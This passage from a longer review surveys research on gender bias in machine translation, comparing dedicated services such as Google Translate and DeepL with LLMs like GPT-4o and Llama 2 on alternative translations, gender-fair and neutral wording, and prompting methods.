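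ChatGPT offered alternatives in another gender more often than Google Translate did, but its main translations showed a comparable pattern. ChatGPT therefore avoided favouring one gender about as well as Google Translate if only the main translation counts, and better if the alternatives count too. Oprea presents the work as descriptive and does not generalize beyond the sentences tested. Even if those sentences were a random sample, a masculine share of 75% among 175 translations would have a margin of error of about six points either way, so the two systems' main translations could still differ modestly.

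### Offering more than one translation

Someone translating "the doctor" may not know that the translation involves a choice of gender. Translation services and chatbots can both make this choice visible by showing several versions.

Google first offered paired feminine and masculine translations for single words from English into French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese, and for Turkish sentences. According to its help page, the feature is still limited to several languages for single words and fewer for short phrases and sentences. Google shows the two results below a notice that they are gender-specific and orders them alphabetically by label, so "feminine" comes before "masculine" in English.

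Google Translate sometimes offers both a masculine and a feminine translation, but a small change to the input can switch this feature off. Lardelli, Dill and colleagues (2024), in *Sparks of Fairness*, used it to translate English nouns into German. Google usually gave both forms for a noun alone, such as "settler", but only one translation when "the" came before it. Piazzolla and colleagues likewise found that the pairs appeared only for inputs of a few words, and Gkovedarou and colleagues note that Greek was not among the supported languages. Most of the sentences that researchers use for testing don't trigger the feature.

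DeepL's alternatives have a broader purpose, which the company presents mainly as adjusting tone and style. According to DeepL's guide, users can click on a word in the translation to see other options, and they often also get several versions of the sentence. In an example from Piazzolla and colleagues, DeepL suggested three Italian versions of "you are a bad friend", two masculine ones with different adjectives and one feminine. The feature covers only certain languages and does not work for file translations.

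Lardelli and colleagues examined how often these alternatives include a non-masculine form. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they translated 115 English nouns for people into German with DeepL, in both singular and plural, and labelled every option it offered. They had first tried 20 of the nouns in Google Translate and Microsoft's Bing as well, but dropped those services because their additional suggestions were usually masculine.

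| DeepL's options | Masculine | Feminine | Gender-inclusive | Gender-neutral | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | 285 (66%) | 79 (18%) | 6 (1%) | 17 (4%) | 44 (10%) |
| Plural | 279 (67%) | 9 (2%) | 45 (11%) | 62 (15%) | 20 (5%) |

One of the inclusive options was "die MinisterInnen" (the ministers), which shows both the masculine and feminine forms, and one of the neutral ones was "die Projektleitung" (the project leadership). Two of the researchers labelled the options separately and agreed on 96% of them.

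The figure of about 67% masculine covers all the options DeepL listed, not just its first choices. For "the colleagues", two of the four options were masculine and two named both women and men. The masculine share was therefore 50%, but a user who looked at the list would have found an inclusive wording. In the singular, there were only 79 feminine options for 115 nouns, so at least 36 nouns had none. In the Greek test, DeepL offered alternatives for only 20 of the 160 open sentences. Nineteen of these were masculine and feminine pairs, and one had a masculine and a neutral version.

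Apple's Translate app has a "grammatical gender" option for translations from English into Spanish, French or Portuguese, which lets the user choose a form for each person whose gender the English doesn't specify. Apple's *Improving How Machine Translations Handle Grammatical Gender Ambiguity* contrasts this with earlier methods that made everyone in a sentence either masculine or feminine. A sentence about a doctor and a nurse has four possible gender combinations, and the earlier methods offered only two.

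GPT-4o had no such interface in the Greek study, but Gkovedarou and colleagues prompted it to produce much the same output. They told it to give masculine, feminine and neutral translations when the gender was ambiguous, and only a neutral one when the sentence had a singular "they". They included examples, such as "the person who inspects" as neutral wording for "inspector".

GPT-4o gave acceptable masculine, feminine and neutral versions for 103 (86%) of the 120 open sentences without "their". In the other 17, only the neutral version was faulty. In some of these, GPT-4o left out the adjective. In others, it wrote "the person who" but then used a job title like "μηχανικός" (mechanic), which the researchers did not accept as neutral even though it is used for both men and women.

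The sentences with "their" were harder. GPT-4o wrote acceptable neutral Greek for 31 of the 40 and gave masculine and feminine forms for three, against its instructions. The other six contained errors, including a pronoun that does not exist in Greek. Google Translate produced no neutral translation for any of the 160 open sentences.

With these instructions, GPT-4o did much better than the services at offering alternatives and neutral wording. This result shows how it performs when a user knows what to ask for. The test was also fairly easy, because one of the examples in the prompt, "The inspector finished the work", differs from the test sentences only in the occupation. Gkovedarou and colleagues question whether the prompt would work as well on more complex texts.

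### German wording that includes everyone

German writers who want to include women or non-binary people can use a neutral noun such as "Lehrkräfte" (teachers), name both genders ("Lehrerinnen und Lehrer") or write a capital I inside the word ("LehrerInnen"). They can also use an asterisk or colon ("Lehrer\*innen", "Lehrer:innen"), which is meant to include non-binary people too. The masculine plural "Lehrer" is still the usual form, so writers who use one of these alternatives often do so deliberately.

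In *Lost in translation?*, Link (2025) tested whether translations into Italian and English preserve German gender-fair wording. The test used 24 versions of a sentence in which a teacher explains the topic to a student. The versions differ in the type of gender-fair wording, in number and in whether the articles are definite. Link entered them into DeepL, Google Translate and Bing, and gave them to ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini with a plain request to translate. Link classified each translation as reflecting the German wording fully, partly or not at all.

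| System | Italian: fully | Partly | Not at all | English: fully | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 15 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 14 |
| Copilot | 10 | 5 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini | 8 | 7 | 9 | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| DeepL | 0 | 4 | 20 | 0 | 1 | 23 |
| Bing | 0 | 4 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Google Translate | 0 | 4 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

In this direct comparison, the chatbots did better than the translation services in both languages. They reflected the wording fully in 33 of 72 Italian translations and 21 of 72 English ones, while the services never did. The services' partial successes in Italian were probably accidental, because they came from "l'insegnante" (the teacher), where the shortened article hides the gender. Google Translate often treated the special characters as a typing error and suggested "Lehrerinnen", which refers only to women.

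The English results depend heavily on the scoring. "The teacher explains the topic to the student" doesn't specify anyone's gender, but Link counted it as a failure because it doesn't show the German writer's deliberate choice. A reader who only wants a translation without gender would accept it. For the versions that name both genders, the chatbots could get full marks with "the male teacher and the female teacher", which is accurate but clumsy. In Italian, the services failed by either standard because they always made the student masculine.

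ChatGPT gave one translation per sentence, while Copilot and Gemini often added alternatives and explanations, some of which were wrong. For example, Copilot described a colon form as gender-neutral and translated it as "un\*una insegnante", which only separates a masculine article from a feminine one. The explanations were also usually in the target language, which is of little use to someone who doesn't know that language well.

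Link then asked the chatbots explicitly to include non-binary people, using the sentences with an asterisk or colon. The results in Italian were mixed:

- ChatGPT used the schwa, a letter that some Italian writers put in place of a gendered ending, in "studentə". But it kept paired masculine and feminine articles in front of the word.
- Gemini mostly avoided gender, for example with "chi insegna spiega l'argomento a chi studia" (whoever teaches explains the topic to whoever studies).
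- Copilot wrote the masculine "allo studente" in the singular and described it as neutral.

The chatbots' advantage was thus mainly in neutral wording and in naming both women and men. The evidence is narrow, though, because all 24 versions use the same two nouns and the same verb, and Link alone judged the translations. A sentence about nurses or engineers, or one with pronouns, might give different results.

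### Which services now run on LLMs

These comparisons seem to set dedicated translation models against LLMs, but that depends on when the researchers ran them. DeepL changed over in stages:

| Date | What changed at DeepL |
|---|---|
| 17 July 2024 | DeepL releases its first translation LLM, for paying customers and four languages |
| November 2024 | Developers can select the LLM for a limited number of languages |
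| April 2025 | The LLM covers every language that the older model handled |
| May and June 2026 | The remaining requests from developers move from the older model to the LLM |
| 30 June 2026 | The menu for choosing a model disappears from the website and apps |

The launch date comes from Lazzaro (2024), *DeepL, long a leader in translation tech, finally embraces LLMs*. At launch, users had to switch the LLM on themselves, and it worked only with English, German, Japanese and Simplified Chinese, according to heise online's *DeepL expands its offering and uses large language model for translations*. The later dates come from DeepL's own account of the change.

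During the transition, two people using DeepL on the same day could get different kinds of model. A DeepL help page from that period describes a menu that let paying users switch between them. Programs reach DeepL through an API, an interface for sending texts and receiving translations automatically. If a program did not specify a model type, DeepL used the older model until the change in May and June 2026. A researcher who kept the default setting in early 2026 would therefore have tested a model more than two years old.

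Google's change is harder to date. Slator's *Google Translate Gets Major Gemini Boost* reports that Google announced on 12 December 2025 that Gemini would improve text translation. But in an earlier announcement, Google had credited "our Gemini models in Translate" with large gains in quality. The December change also did not reach every country and language at once. Yao describes its benefits for idioms, local expressions and slang, but does not mention gender.

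These dates affect how to read the studies. Piazzolla and colleagues and Lardelli and colleagues tested DeepL before it had an LLM. In the Greek study by Gkovedarou and colleagues, DeepL had the best results for women, but these may come from either kind of model. The study was published in June 2025, and DeepL's LLM may have begun to handle Greek at any point up to April 2025. Gkovedarou and colleagues say they used a GPT-4o version from August 2024, but they do not name the models behind the two translation services. Oprea's study appeared eleven days before Google's December announcement, so it does not cover that upgrade.

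Until about 2024, comparing Google Translate with ChatGPT roughly meant comparing a dedicated model with an LLM. Where Gemini now produces Google's translations, both products run on LLMs. If ChatGPT does better in a new test, the cause could be its training, its hidden instructions or the way each product presents its answers, so the result would not show that LLMs handle gender better than dedicated models. An improvement in Google Translate is likewise no longer evidence in favour of dedicated models.

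DeepL now uses a specialized LLM, so a test against ChatGPT compares a specialized LLM with a general one. DeepL reports that language experts preferred its translations 1.7 times as often as those of ChatGPT-4. That figure measures overall quality, which is a poor guide to accuracy on gender. In tests by Piazzolla and colleagues, Google had the best general quality score in Spanish and French, but DeepL was more accurate on gender in both.

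According to DeepL's *Changelog*, its custom instructions have worked with every model type since 17 June 2026. A new version of the Greek study could therefore give DeepL some of the rules that GPT-4o received. None of the studies described here gave DeepL such rules.

Chatbots also change. The ChatGPT that Ghosh and Caliskan tested in 2023 ran on a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, which was already out of date when the Greek study appeared. Their results are now mainly of historical interest, and a current user should not expect the same pronouns.

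### Small samples and single runs

A product can also give different answers to the same request without any announced change. Of these researchers, only Ghosh and Caliskan report systematic repeats. In Bengali, 46 of the 50 occupations got the same pronoun on all ten days, and the other four varied only during the first three days, so a single run would have given nearly the same results. But the repeats covered only about three weeks, and longer texts leave more room for variation than a sentence with one pronoun. Link noticed that Gemini sometimes gave one translation and sometimes several for similar requests.

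Large differences can be convincing even in small samples. In the Greek sentences about women, Google Translate made 14 errors in 40 and GPT-4o made two, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. A single example, such as Google Translate's rendering of a construction worker as a building, can show that a system makes an error, but not how often.

Small samples are much weaker evidence that a system is reliable. DeepL made no errors in the 40 Greek sentences about women, but a system with a true error rate of 7% would translate 40 such sentences without a mistake about one time in twenty. Researchers would need about 280 sentences for each system to tell an error rate of 5% from one of 1% with reasonable confidence, and the sentences would have to differ in more than the job title.

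Researchers testing DeepL could at least record which kind of model handled each request. DeepL's *Understanding model types* explains that the API can return a label with this information. The API includes the label only if the request specifies a model type. The label does not give the exact version, so it would not distinguish between the upgrades that DeepL made to its LLM in April 2025, November 2025 and March 2026.

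## Prompting experiments that ask for the correct gender or for both

GPT-4o gave several Greek versions of a sentence because its prompt included rules and examples for doing so. A simple request works less reliably, and a prompt that corrects one person's gender can make the translation wrong for someone else.

### Asking for every version

In 2023, Vanmassenhove tested whether GPT-3.5, then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, would offer several translations on request. The test used 50 English sentences from TED talks in which the words for people are labelled masculine, feminine or ambiguous. One prompt asked only for an Italian translation, and the other also asked for all possible gender alternatives.

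With the plain request, GPT-3.5 covered every valid alternative in 5 of the 50 sentences. Three of those translations used a double ending such as "voltato/a" (turned), and two needed no gendered word. In 43 sentences it left out at least one valid version, usually the feminine one. This is a strict standard, because the prompt had not asked for alternatives. In the other two sentences it made errors, translating a female classmate as "compagno" (masculine) and "our child", referring to a girl, as "figlio" (son).

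The explicit request raised the number of fully correct answers to 16, but it also raised the number of sentences with gender errors from 2 to 17. Half of the sentences still lacked a valid alternative, and the missing version was always feminine. For a sentence about "my mother", GPT-3.5 gave one correct translation and three others about a father, a brother and a sister. For "I'm a psychiatrist", it correctly gave a masculine and a feminine version, but also gave two about a male gynaecologist.

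Some increase in errors was likely, since each additional translation could be wrong. The prompt's wording may also have contributed, because it didn't say to keep the gender of words like "mother". These results are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4o did much better in the 2025 Greek test, although its prompt was more detailed and the sentences were much simpler.

*Gender-specific Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, by Sánchez, Andrews and colleagues, used a more structured prompt to request two translations of each sentence. The prompt included eight examples, each with a masculine and a feminine version. For instance, "I have friends who are orphans" had one Spanish translation with "amigos huérfanos" and one with "amigas huérfanas". The LLM was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, usually written "LLaMa" in the paper. The comparison system, NLLB-200 with 3 billion parameters,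 received only the sentence and produced one translation.

The table gives average BLEU scores for nine languages. BLEU measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human reference. Each sentence here had a masculine and a feminine reference.

| Translation | Score against masculine reference | Score against feminine reference |
|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 | 40.1 | 28.7 |
| Llama 2, ordinary prompt | 41.6 | 30.9 |
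| Llama 2, masculine version | 41.6 | 30.1 |
| Llama 2, feminine version | 31.8 | 39.6 |

Llama 2's feminine version scored 10.9 points higher than NLLB-200 on the feminine reference. With an ordinary prompt, Llama 2 led by 2.3 points. About four fifths of its advantage therefore came from the request for a feminine version, which NLLB-200 was not given.

The researchers also asked Llama 2 for masculine and feminine versions of sentences from Gold BUG in which a pronoun settles the person's gender, so the correct noun should be the same in both. In all six languages tested, the feminine versions were less accurate than Llama 2's ordinary translations, with 34.2% against 50.0% in Spanish and 52.4% against 67.8% in German. Asking for feminine forms probably made Llama 2 translate some men as women. The comparison leaves out sentences for which Llama 2 gave an empty or incomplete answer, so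 a user would have seen more failures than these figures include.

On general texts, where few words depend on a person's gender, Llama 2's masculine translations scored only 1.4 BLEU points higher on average than its feminine ones, so the model did not switch the gender of every word it could.

### Rewriting a finished translation

Software can also produce the gender alternatives after translation. *Evaluating Gender Bias in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English* (Rarrick, Naik and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to do this for English translations from Turkish, Hungarian, Finnish and Persian.

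In English this mostly means changing pronouns, but a replacement list isn't enough because "her" corresponds to "him" in "I saw her" and to "his" in "her book". The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 rewrite the sentence with singular "they" first, which distinguishes "them" from "their". Fixed rules then turned the neutral version into masculine and feminine ones. For example, "one of his" became "one of theirs" and then "one of hers".

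With five examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5's neutral versions were correct in 96.8% to 98.9% of cases, depending on the language. This was slightly better than an older, mainly rule-based program, which scored 94.4% to 96.2%. GPT-3.5's masculine and feminine versions were correct about 99% of the time. Most of its errors were either unrelated changes to the text or answers of "none", as if the sentence needed no rewriting. It also turned "She saw her play baseball" into a sentence about people who saw themselves play.

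These figures cover only the easier part of the collection. Rarrick and colleagues left out sentences with gendered nouns such as "sister" and a few with three or more people to rewrite, which left 2,654 of 5,828 sentences. Gendered nouns are harder because the right answer depends on the source sentence. Turkish "kardeş" means a brother or a sister, so a translation with "sister" can have a masculine alternative, but "kız kardeş" always means a sister. GPT-3.5 was given only the English, which does not show which Turkish term the source used.

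This method works on finished text, so a company could add it to any translation service and offer several versions, even if a dedicated model does the translating.

### Worked examples for Llama 2

Sant and colleagues wanted a prompt that would make an LLM use the gender indicated by the pronoun without telling it which gender that was. They wrote six new prompts, each with five example translations, and scored them on WinoMT using the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. The table gives gender accuracy in percent and the F1 score for feminine nouns.

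| Contents of the prompt | Catalan accuracy | Catalan feminine F1 | Spanish accuracy | Spanish feminine F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General examples (starting point) | 46.4 | 35.5 | 53.3 | 41.6 |
| Examples from TED talks | 46.9 | 39.4 | 49.9 | 35.4 |
| TED-talk examples and a description of the bias | 46.9 | 40.7 | 50.6 | 38.7 |
| Invented examples with more women and unstereotypical jobs | 46.6 | 43.2 | 49.8 | 37.5 |
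| Invented examples with detailed steps (better of two versions) | 55.2 | 56.7 | 60.6 | 56.8 |
| Invented examples with a short step | 58.8 | 60.5 | 65.0 | 63.6 |

The description of the bias explained that Spanish marks gender on more words than English, listed the clues to look for, and included an instruction to choose a gender at random where the text gave none. With this description, accuracy barely changed in Catalan and fell by 2.7 points in Spanish. The invented examples alone did no better overall, although they raised the feminine score in Catalan by almost eight points.

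Accuracy rose clearly only when the examples also showed how to find the right gender. One of the Spanish examples in the best prompt has these parts:

- English sentence: "The carpenter asked the CEO if she liked the new furniture."
- Worked step: "she" (F) → "the CEO" (Female) → "la directora general"
- Spanish translation: "La carpintera preguntó a la directora general si le gustaban los muebles nuevos."

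The longer prompts broke the same task into five numbered steps, from listing the people in the sentence to translating it. They helped less than the single line with arrows.

Sant and colleagues describe this as chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The longer prompts lead the model to write such steps because they end with the number 1, which marks the first step. But the best prompt, as printed in the paper, ends with the label for the translation, which leads the model to translate immediately. If the researchers ran it in that form, Llama 2 may have improved without writing out any reasoning, because the examples connected each pronoun to a noun.

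### Does the improvement carry over?

The researchers chose the best of six prompts by its WinoMT score, so that score could be too high, but a gain of about 12 points over 3,888 sentences is much too large to come from picking the luckiest prompt. A more serious problem is that the invented examples copy WinoMT's sentence pattern of two jobs and one pronoun. At least five of their ten job titles, including "nurse" and "housekeeper", also appear in WinoMT.

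Sant and colleagues therefore tried the prompt on two other test sets. The table compares its gender accuracy, in percent, with that of the general examples.

| Test set | Catalan, general examples | Catalan, best prompt | Spanish, general examples | Spanish, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoMT | 46.4 | 58.8 | 53.3 | 65.0 |
| Gold BUG | 57.8 | 59.8 | 58.9 | 63.7 |
| MuST-SHE | 88.1 | 88.4 | 91.0 | 92.0 |

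Accuracy on Gold BUG rose by only 2 to 5 points, but the feminine F1 score rose from 39.3 to 58.7 in Catalan and from 37.0 to 58.9 in Spanish. Gold BUG's sentences do not follow WinoMT's templates, so the improvement was not just a result of Llama 2 learning the test format from the prompt. The prompt made almost no difference on MuST-SHE, which tests more than matching nouns to pronouns.

The prompt slightly lowered the quality of translations of general texts. On one set, BLEU dropped from 29.9 to 28.4 in Catalan and from 22.9 to 21.8 in Spanish. A user could avoid this drop by using the prompt only for sentences about people, but would first have to identify those sentences.

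The examples may have another side effect. In each of them, the English leaves one person's gender open, but the translation has to specify it. In four of the five, that person gets the opposite gender to the person with the pronoun. Llama 2 could have learned to do the same, but WinoMT would not detect this because it scores only the person with the pronoun.

Even with the best prompt, Llama 2 mostly caught up with dedicated models rather than overtaking them. In Spanish, it scored above M2M-100 on WinoMT but below NLLB-200 and Google Translate. In Catalan, it scored slightly above Google Translate but below NLLB-200.

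### When the model works out the gender first

In *Fine-grained Gender Control in Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 itself name the person and their gender before translating, following examples in the prompt that did the same. They used two-sentence passages from MT-GenEval in which only the first sentence reveals the gender of the person in the second. The table shows accuracy for women, in percent.

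| System | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 | 70.0 | 54.0 | 52.0 |
| GPT-3.5 with ordinary examples | 85.8 | 86.5 | 72.7 |
| GPT-3.5, stating the gender before translating | 90.4 | 88.0 | 76.3 |
| GPT-3.5, with the gender supplied in the prompt | 94.4 | 89.7 | 81.2 |
| NLLB-200 after extra training on gender | 97.0 | 87.5 | 91.4 |

Adding the intermediate step to a prompt with ordinary examples raised scores by 1.5 to 4.6 points. The gain was much smaller than on WinoMT, but GPT-3.5 also started from a higher score. It did better still when the researchers supplied the gender, so it probably inferred the wrong gender in some cases.

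The ordinary NLLB-200 scored far below GPT-3.5, but after extra training on gender it had the highest score in Spanish and Italian without any instructions. That training reduced its general quality score, by 4.5 BLEU points in Spanish. It also affected how the model translated people whose gender the text left open. On WinoMT, the retrained model nearly always gave them the same gender as the person with the pronoun.

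Ordinary training in translation can help about as much as a special prompt. With the plain prompts that Manna and colleagues used, TowerInstruct scored 9.7 points higher than Llama 2 on WinoMT in Italian. Sant and colleagues' best prompt brought a gain of about 12 points in Spanish and Catalan. The comparison is rough because the languages differ, but it suggests that a special prompt can partly make up for missing translation training.

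Worked steps also help little when the text contains no clue to gender. Manna and colleagues still found a masculine default in every model family in their November 2026 tests when the source had no "he" or "she", even in models that had become much better at following pronouns. A prompt that improves accuracy on stated gender therefore needs a separate test on sentences that leave gender unstated.

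Newer reasoning models write out intermediate steps without a special prompt, so they might not need examples like these, but none of the prompting experiments described here included such a model. In Zahraei and Emami's results, "reasoning" refers to a type of sentence in their test, and the version of GPT-4 they used predates OpenAI's reasoning models.

### Telling the system each person's gender

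Sometimes the user knows a person's gender even though the text doesn't state it. Lee and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 with prompts that included this information, such as a note to use "she/her" for the doctor and "he/him" for the nurse.

They also gave NLLB-200 the information simply by putting "MALE:" or "FEMALE:" before the English text. The table gives gender accuracy in percent for TED talk sentences whose translation depends on the speaker's gender.

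| System | How it received the speaker's gender | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200, 1.3 billion parameters | Not at all | 58.7 | 59.6 |
| NLLB-200, 1.3 billion parameters | One-word prefix | 81.2 | 84.7 |
| NLLB-200, 600 million parameters | Separately trained model for each gender | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Llama 2 chat | Not at all | 54.3 | 54.1 |
| Llama 2 chat | Instruction | 94.0 | 89.8 |
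| GPT-3.5 | Not at all | 56.7 | 51.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | Instruction | 95.3 | 94.4 |

Without the gender information, every system scored between 50% and 60%, as expected when the text gives no clue. The prefix raised NLLB-200's accuracy by more than 20 points, although its developers had not designed it to take one. The LLMs still used the information better. In Italian, though, Llama 2 scored only two points higher than the separately trained NLLB-200 models, each less than a hundredth of its size.

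These scores may be somewhat too high, because the method counts only translations that contain one of the expected gendered words. In a related Spanish test, the method could score 67% of GPT-3.5's translations. When Lee and colleagues used an LLM to judge all of them, accuracy was 94.7% for the translations that the first method covered, but 79.9% for the rest.

The instructions worked less well for women than for men. On GATE, a test set whose sentences have up to three people of unstated gender, GPT-3.5 used the gender stated in the prompt for men at least 96% of the time in Spanish, French and Italian. For women, it did so 92.3% of the time in Spanish, 81.0% in French and 77.9% in Italian. Llama 2 did so only 49.7% of the time for women in Italian. Sentences with a man and a woman were also harder than sentences with two people of the same gender.

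Specifying only one person's gender can cause a new error. In WinoMT sentences, the pronoun determines one person's gender, and Lee and colleagues specified the opposite gender for the other person. The table shows GPT-3.5's percentage accuracy in Spanish.

| Information in the prompt | Person whose gender the pronoun settles | Other person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4 | 41.6 |
| Gender of the other person | 39.2 | 93.9 |
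| Gender of both people | 84.3 | 91.1 |

With one instruction, GPT-3.5 usually gave the correct gender for the person named in the instruction, but its accuracy for the person the pronoun referred to fell by 23 points. The model often applied the instruction to both people. Such a prompt should therefore specify everyone's gender, even when it is already clear from the English.

More general instructions can also have side effects. *FairTranslate* (2025) tested English-to-French translation with a plain prompt and with prompts that added moral or linguistic guidance. With more detailed guidance, scores for gender-inclusive forms tended to rise and scores for masculine and feminine forms tended to fall. The masculine scores fell more steeply but remained the highest. A smaller gap between genders can partly reflect worse translations for men, so researchers need to report each group's score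 as well as the gap.

### Is it fair to compare a prompted LLM with an unprompted service?

If only the LLM receives the speaker's gender, comparing it with a translation system partly measures the effect of having that information. In French, GPT-3.5 with the gender instruction was 36.6 points ahead of NLLB-200 without any gender information. When NLLB-200 received the gender in a prefix, the lead fell to 14.1 points. In Italian, it fell from 34.8 to 9.7 points. Most of the original lead therefore came from NLLB-200 lacking the information, although GPT-3.5 also used it more effectively.

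Sant and colleagues' prompt is less of a problem in this respect, because it shows the model a method and leaves it to work out the gender. But they tried several prompts on WinoMT and reported the best, while the dedicated models ran unmodified. A fairer test would use one set of sentences to choose the prompt and another to compare the systems. It would also include a dedicated model with similar help, such as a prefix, extra training or a program that rewrites its output.

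A system that offers both a masculine and a feminine translation is more likely to include the one the user needs than a system that offers only one. If a test counted only whether the right translation appeared, an LLM could score better by listing more alternatives. Vanmassenhove avoided this by also counting the wrong alternatives, and found that GPT-3.5's longer answers contained many more errors.

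It is still reasonable to compare prompted LLMs with ordinary services, because the ability to follow written instructions is an advantage for users, and a test that ignored it would underestimate what an LLM can do. A prefix such as "FEMALE:" is less flexible because it cannot show which of two people it applies to.

A translator who knows everyone's gender and is choosing a tool needs to compare the best result each tool can produce. But to find out whether LLMs are less biased than dedicated models, researchers need to give both the same information or give neither any help. Manna and colleagues used plain prompts because they wanted to study the models, not the effect of prompt design.

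Plain prompts are also closer to everyday use, because a user who doesn't realize that the translation requires choosing a gender has no reason to mention gender.

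## Tests of gender-neutral wording, with and without instructions

Most of the tests so far score the choice between masculine and feminine forms. A translator can also avoid that choice with gender-neutral wording, but dedicated models and LLMs don't often do this unless asked.

### How a translator avoids gender

Italian marks gender on so many words that changing the noun is often not enough. The translator can name a group or an institution instead of its members, so that "the doctors" becomes "il personale medico" (the medical staff). The translator can also describe what people do, so that "the writers" becomes "chi scrive" (those who write). Sometimes a small change is enough, such as replacing the masculine "tutti i colleghi" (all the colleagues) with "ogni collega" (each colleague), which fits anyone because the singular "collega" is the same for men and women.

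In German, the masculine "die Berater" (the counsellors) can be replaced with "die Beratenden" (those who counsel), a neutral noun formed from the verb. A phrase such as "Menschen in Rente" (people in retirement) can replace the masculine "Rentner" (pensioners). French also has collective nouns, such as "le personnel enseignant" (the teaching staff). A translator can sometimes leave out a pronoun that would show gender.

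All of these use standard words. Some writers prefer new forms, which explicitly include people who are neither men nor women. In a doctoral thesis, Piergentili treats standard wording and new forms as separate directions, the first conservative and the second innovative. The new forms include Italian "scienziat\*" and "scienziatə" (scientist), with an asterisk or a schwa instead of a gendered ending. French has the pronoun "iel", a blend of "il" (he) and "elle" (she), and spellings such as "diététicien.ne" (dietitian). One German proposal adds another gender with the ending "-ens", so that "the reader" becomes "dens Lesens".

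Neutral wording is rare in ordinary translations partly because it is rare in the texts that systems are trained on. Professional translations of European Parliament debates, for example, mostly use masculine forms for mixed or unspecified groups. The variety of neutral wording may also contribute. A translation system favours the most likely next word, so the standard masculine noun has an advantage if the probability of neutral wording is divided among many phrases. In *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025), three professional translators per language wrote neutral versions of the same 200 sentences in Spanish, German and Greek. Their solutions were identical in only 9% to 15% of cases.

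### Amazon Translate, DeepL and GPT-4 on parliamentary debates

GeNTE is a test set of 1,500 English sentences from European Parliament debates, each with an ordinary Italian translation and a gender-neutral one. Half of the English sentences don't show the gender of the people they mention. *A Prompt Response to the Demand for Automatic Gender-Neutral Translation* (Savoldi, Piergentili and colleagues, 2024) uses these 750 ambiguous sentences to compare Amazon Translate, DeepL and GPT-4. DeepL released its first LLM only later that year, so the comparison is between two dedicated systems and an LLM.

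Three of the researchers, all native speakers of Italian, judged the same 200 sentences for every system and prompt. They called a translation fully neutral if it used gender-neutral wording for everyone who needed it, and partly neutral if it did so for only some of them.

With an ordinary translation request, all three systems did equally badly, and only about 3% of the translations (roughly six in 200) were fully or partly neutral. Most of these seem to have happened by accident, through literal translation. For example, "we have addressed" became "abbiamo affrontato", whose participle does not change with the speakers' gender, whereas the human translator had written the masculine "ci siamo occupati".

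The researchers then gave GPT-4 three kinds of prompt, each with three worked examples:

- The contrastive prompt showed an English sentence, a gendered Italian translation and a neutral one, without any instruction.
- Another prompt asked for neutral language and showed how to find the relevant expressions in the English, find a neutral Italian version of each and then translate the sentence.
- The last prompt also asked for neutral language, but its examples began with a gendered Italian translation and then replaced the gendered words.

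One example from the contrastive prompt looks like this, with each version shortened to the part that matters:

- English: "... accountability of the writers?"
- Italian, gendered: "... la responsabilità degli scrittori?"
- Italian, neutral: "... la responsabilità di chi scrive?"

With these prompts, GPT-4 produced fully neutral translations about 65% to 70% of the time and partly neutral ones about 15%. The prompt that started from the English did slightly worse than the other two. In one output, GPT-4 translated "the judges" as "l'autorità giudiziaria" (the judicial authority), which the evaluator found fully acceptable.

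The researchers tried each prompt with examples whose nouns also occur in the test sentences and with examples whose nouns never do. GPT-4 produced about the same share of neutral translations in both cases, so it was not simply copying the examples. Its wording was slightly less acceptable when the examples and test sentences had different nouns.

The evaluators also rated how natural and accurate the neutral wording was. With the best prompts, they fully accepted more than 60% of it and found about 20% to 30% borderline. If these percentages refer to the translations with at least some neutral wording, GPT-4 gave an acceptable result for about half of all sentences.

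Without instructions, the LLM had no advantage in gender-neutral wording. It was also somewhat weaker at translating parliamentary texts in general, with a BLEU score of 25.1 against 31.0 for Amazon and 30.8 for DeepL. Its advantage came from the prompts, and the translation services received no comparable instructions. DeepL now accepts instructions to use neutral job titles, so the 2024 result no longer shows the best that a DeepL user can get.

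The manual counts are more reliable than the automatic ones here. A classifier designed for GeNTE labelled many more of the services' translations as neutral than the evaluators did. It also checks only for gender, so it could accept "sono triste" (I am sad) as a neutral translation of "I am happy".

### Recognizing that a sentence should be neutral, and writing it that way

Savoldi and colleagues tested only sentences where neutral wording was appropriate, but a useful system also has to keep the gender when the text states it. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* introduced mGeNTE, which extends GeNTE from Italian to Spanish, German and Greek. Each language has 750 sentences that leave the gender open and 750 that state it, for example with "Mrs" or "him". The researchers changed the gender in some sentences so that women and men appeared about equally often.

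The test covered five open LLMs: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion, Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion, Gemma 2 with 9 billion and Phi 4 with 14 billion. Each model was prompted to label the English sentence as gendered or neutral and then translate it accordingly. The prompt included four examples, two gendered and two neutral.

The models labelled sentences well, with average F1 scores over the two categories ranging from 0.88 for the smaller Llama and Phi 4 to 0.94 for the larger Llama. They consistently used the right gender when the English stated it, but produced neutral translations much less reliably. Models often gave gendered translations for more than half of the sentences they had labelled neutral.

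Qwen did best overall, and it followed its own "neutral" labels fairly consistently in Spanish and German. Phi 4 did so only in German. Neutral translations were least common in Greek and Italian. The models' Greek was weaker in general, which may explain the result there, but their Italian was otherwise about as good as their Spanish.

More detailed prompts helped, especially with the larger models. The most detailed prompt told the model it was a translator specializing in gender-neutral language and listed techniques such as using collective nouns and rephrasing. Without the role description and the list, the larger Llama fell to the level of the small models.

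The researchers also measured how strongly each part of the prompt influenced Qwen. For each word or word fragment, they calculated how much the scores behind the output would change if the model's numerical representation of it changed slightly. They multiplied this by the representation itself and ignored the sign, so a high number means a strong influence in either direction.

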